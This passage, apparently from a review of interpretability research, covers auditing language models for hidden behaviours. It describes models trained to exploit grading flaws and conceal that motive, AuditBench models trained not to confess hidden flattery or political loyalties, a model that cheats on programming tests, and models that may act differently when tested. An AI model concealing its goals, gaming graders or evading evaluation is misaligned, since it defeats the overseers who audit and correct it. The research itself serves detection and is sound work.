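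Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained in 2025 to exploit flaws in how AI systems are graded. Part of its training data described a fictional Oxford study of these flaws, and further training taught it to hide its motive. AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the motive without searching the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. SAEs trained on the same general text did not help.

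This success might partly reflect the elicitation confounder. The part of the autoencoder that generates descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the fictional study too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder drew out this knowledge. However, the general motive did not appear in descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer, which suggests the activations also mattered.

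A larger comparison gives more support to watching outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

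The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. In one case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with SAE latents, up from 1, but in 15 with each of two outputs-only tools.

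Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but didn't reach the right conclusion. For a model that cheats on programming tests, an SAE showed latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted secrets are easier for these tools. Fine-tuning can make a concept active even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. An ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the related concept doesn't stand out. An activation oracle may then do little more than reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion.

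### Whether running the model is the only way

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an older argument, suggests that neither internals nor past outputs can support detailed forecasts. It compares advanced AI to an ecosystem. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its future state is to let it run.

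If an advanced AI is irreducible, the most efficient way to learn what it will do in an environment is to run it there. The essay says simplified models can make reliable predictions, as the gas laws do for a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules. But it suggests that such predictions will probably be limited in scope, and that detailed study of circuits is unlikely to improve on them.

A reader replied that details of the internals might make general predictions possible. Someone who understood roughly how AlphaZero, a chess program, searches for moves and evaluates positions could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently depending on the result. The essay's author agreed that general predictions were more promising, but thought safety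 plans should focus on making it less dangerous to run the model.

Levy and colleagues' forecasters and Gao and colleagues' analysis of the bracket counter are shortcuts that gave general predictions. Only Gao and colleagues' predictions came from understanding a mechanism, and the network they studied was small and trained to be readable.
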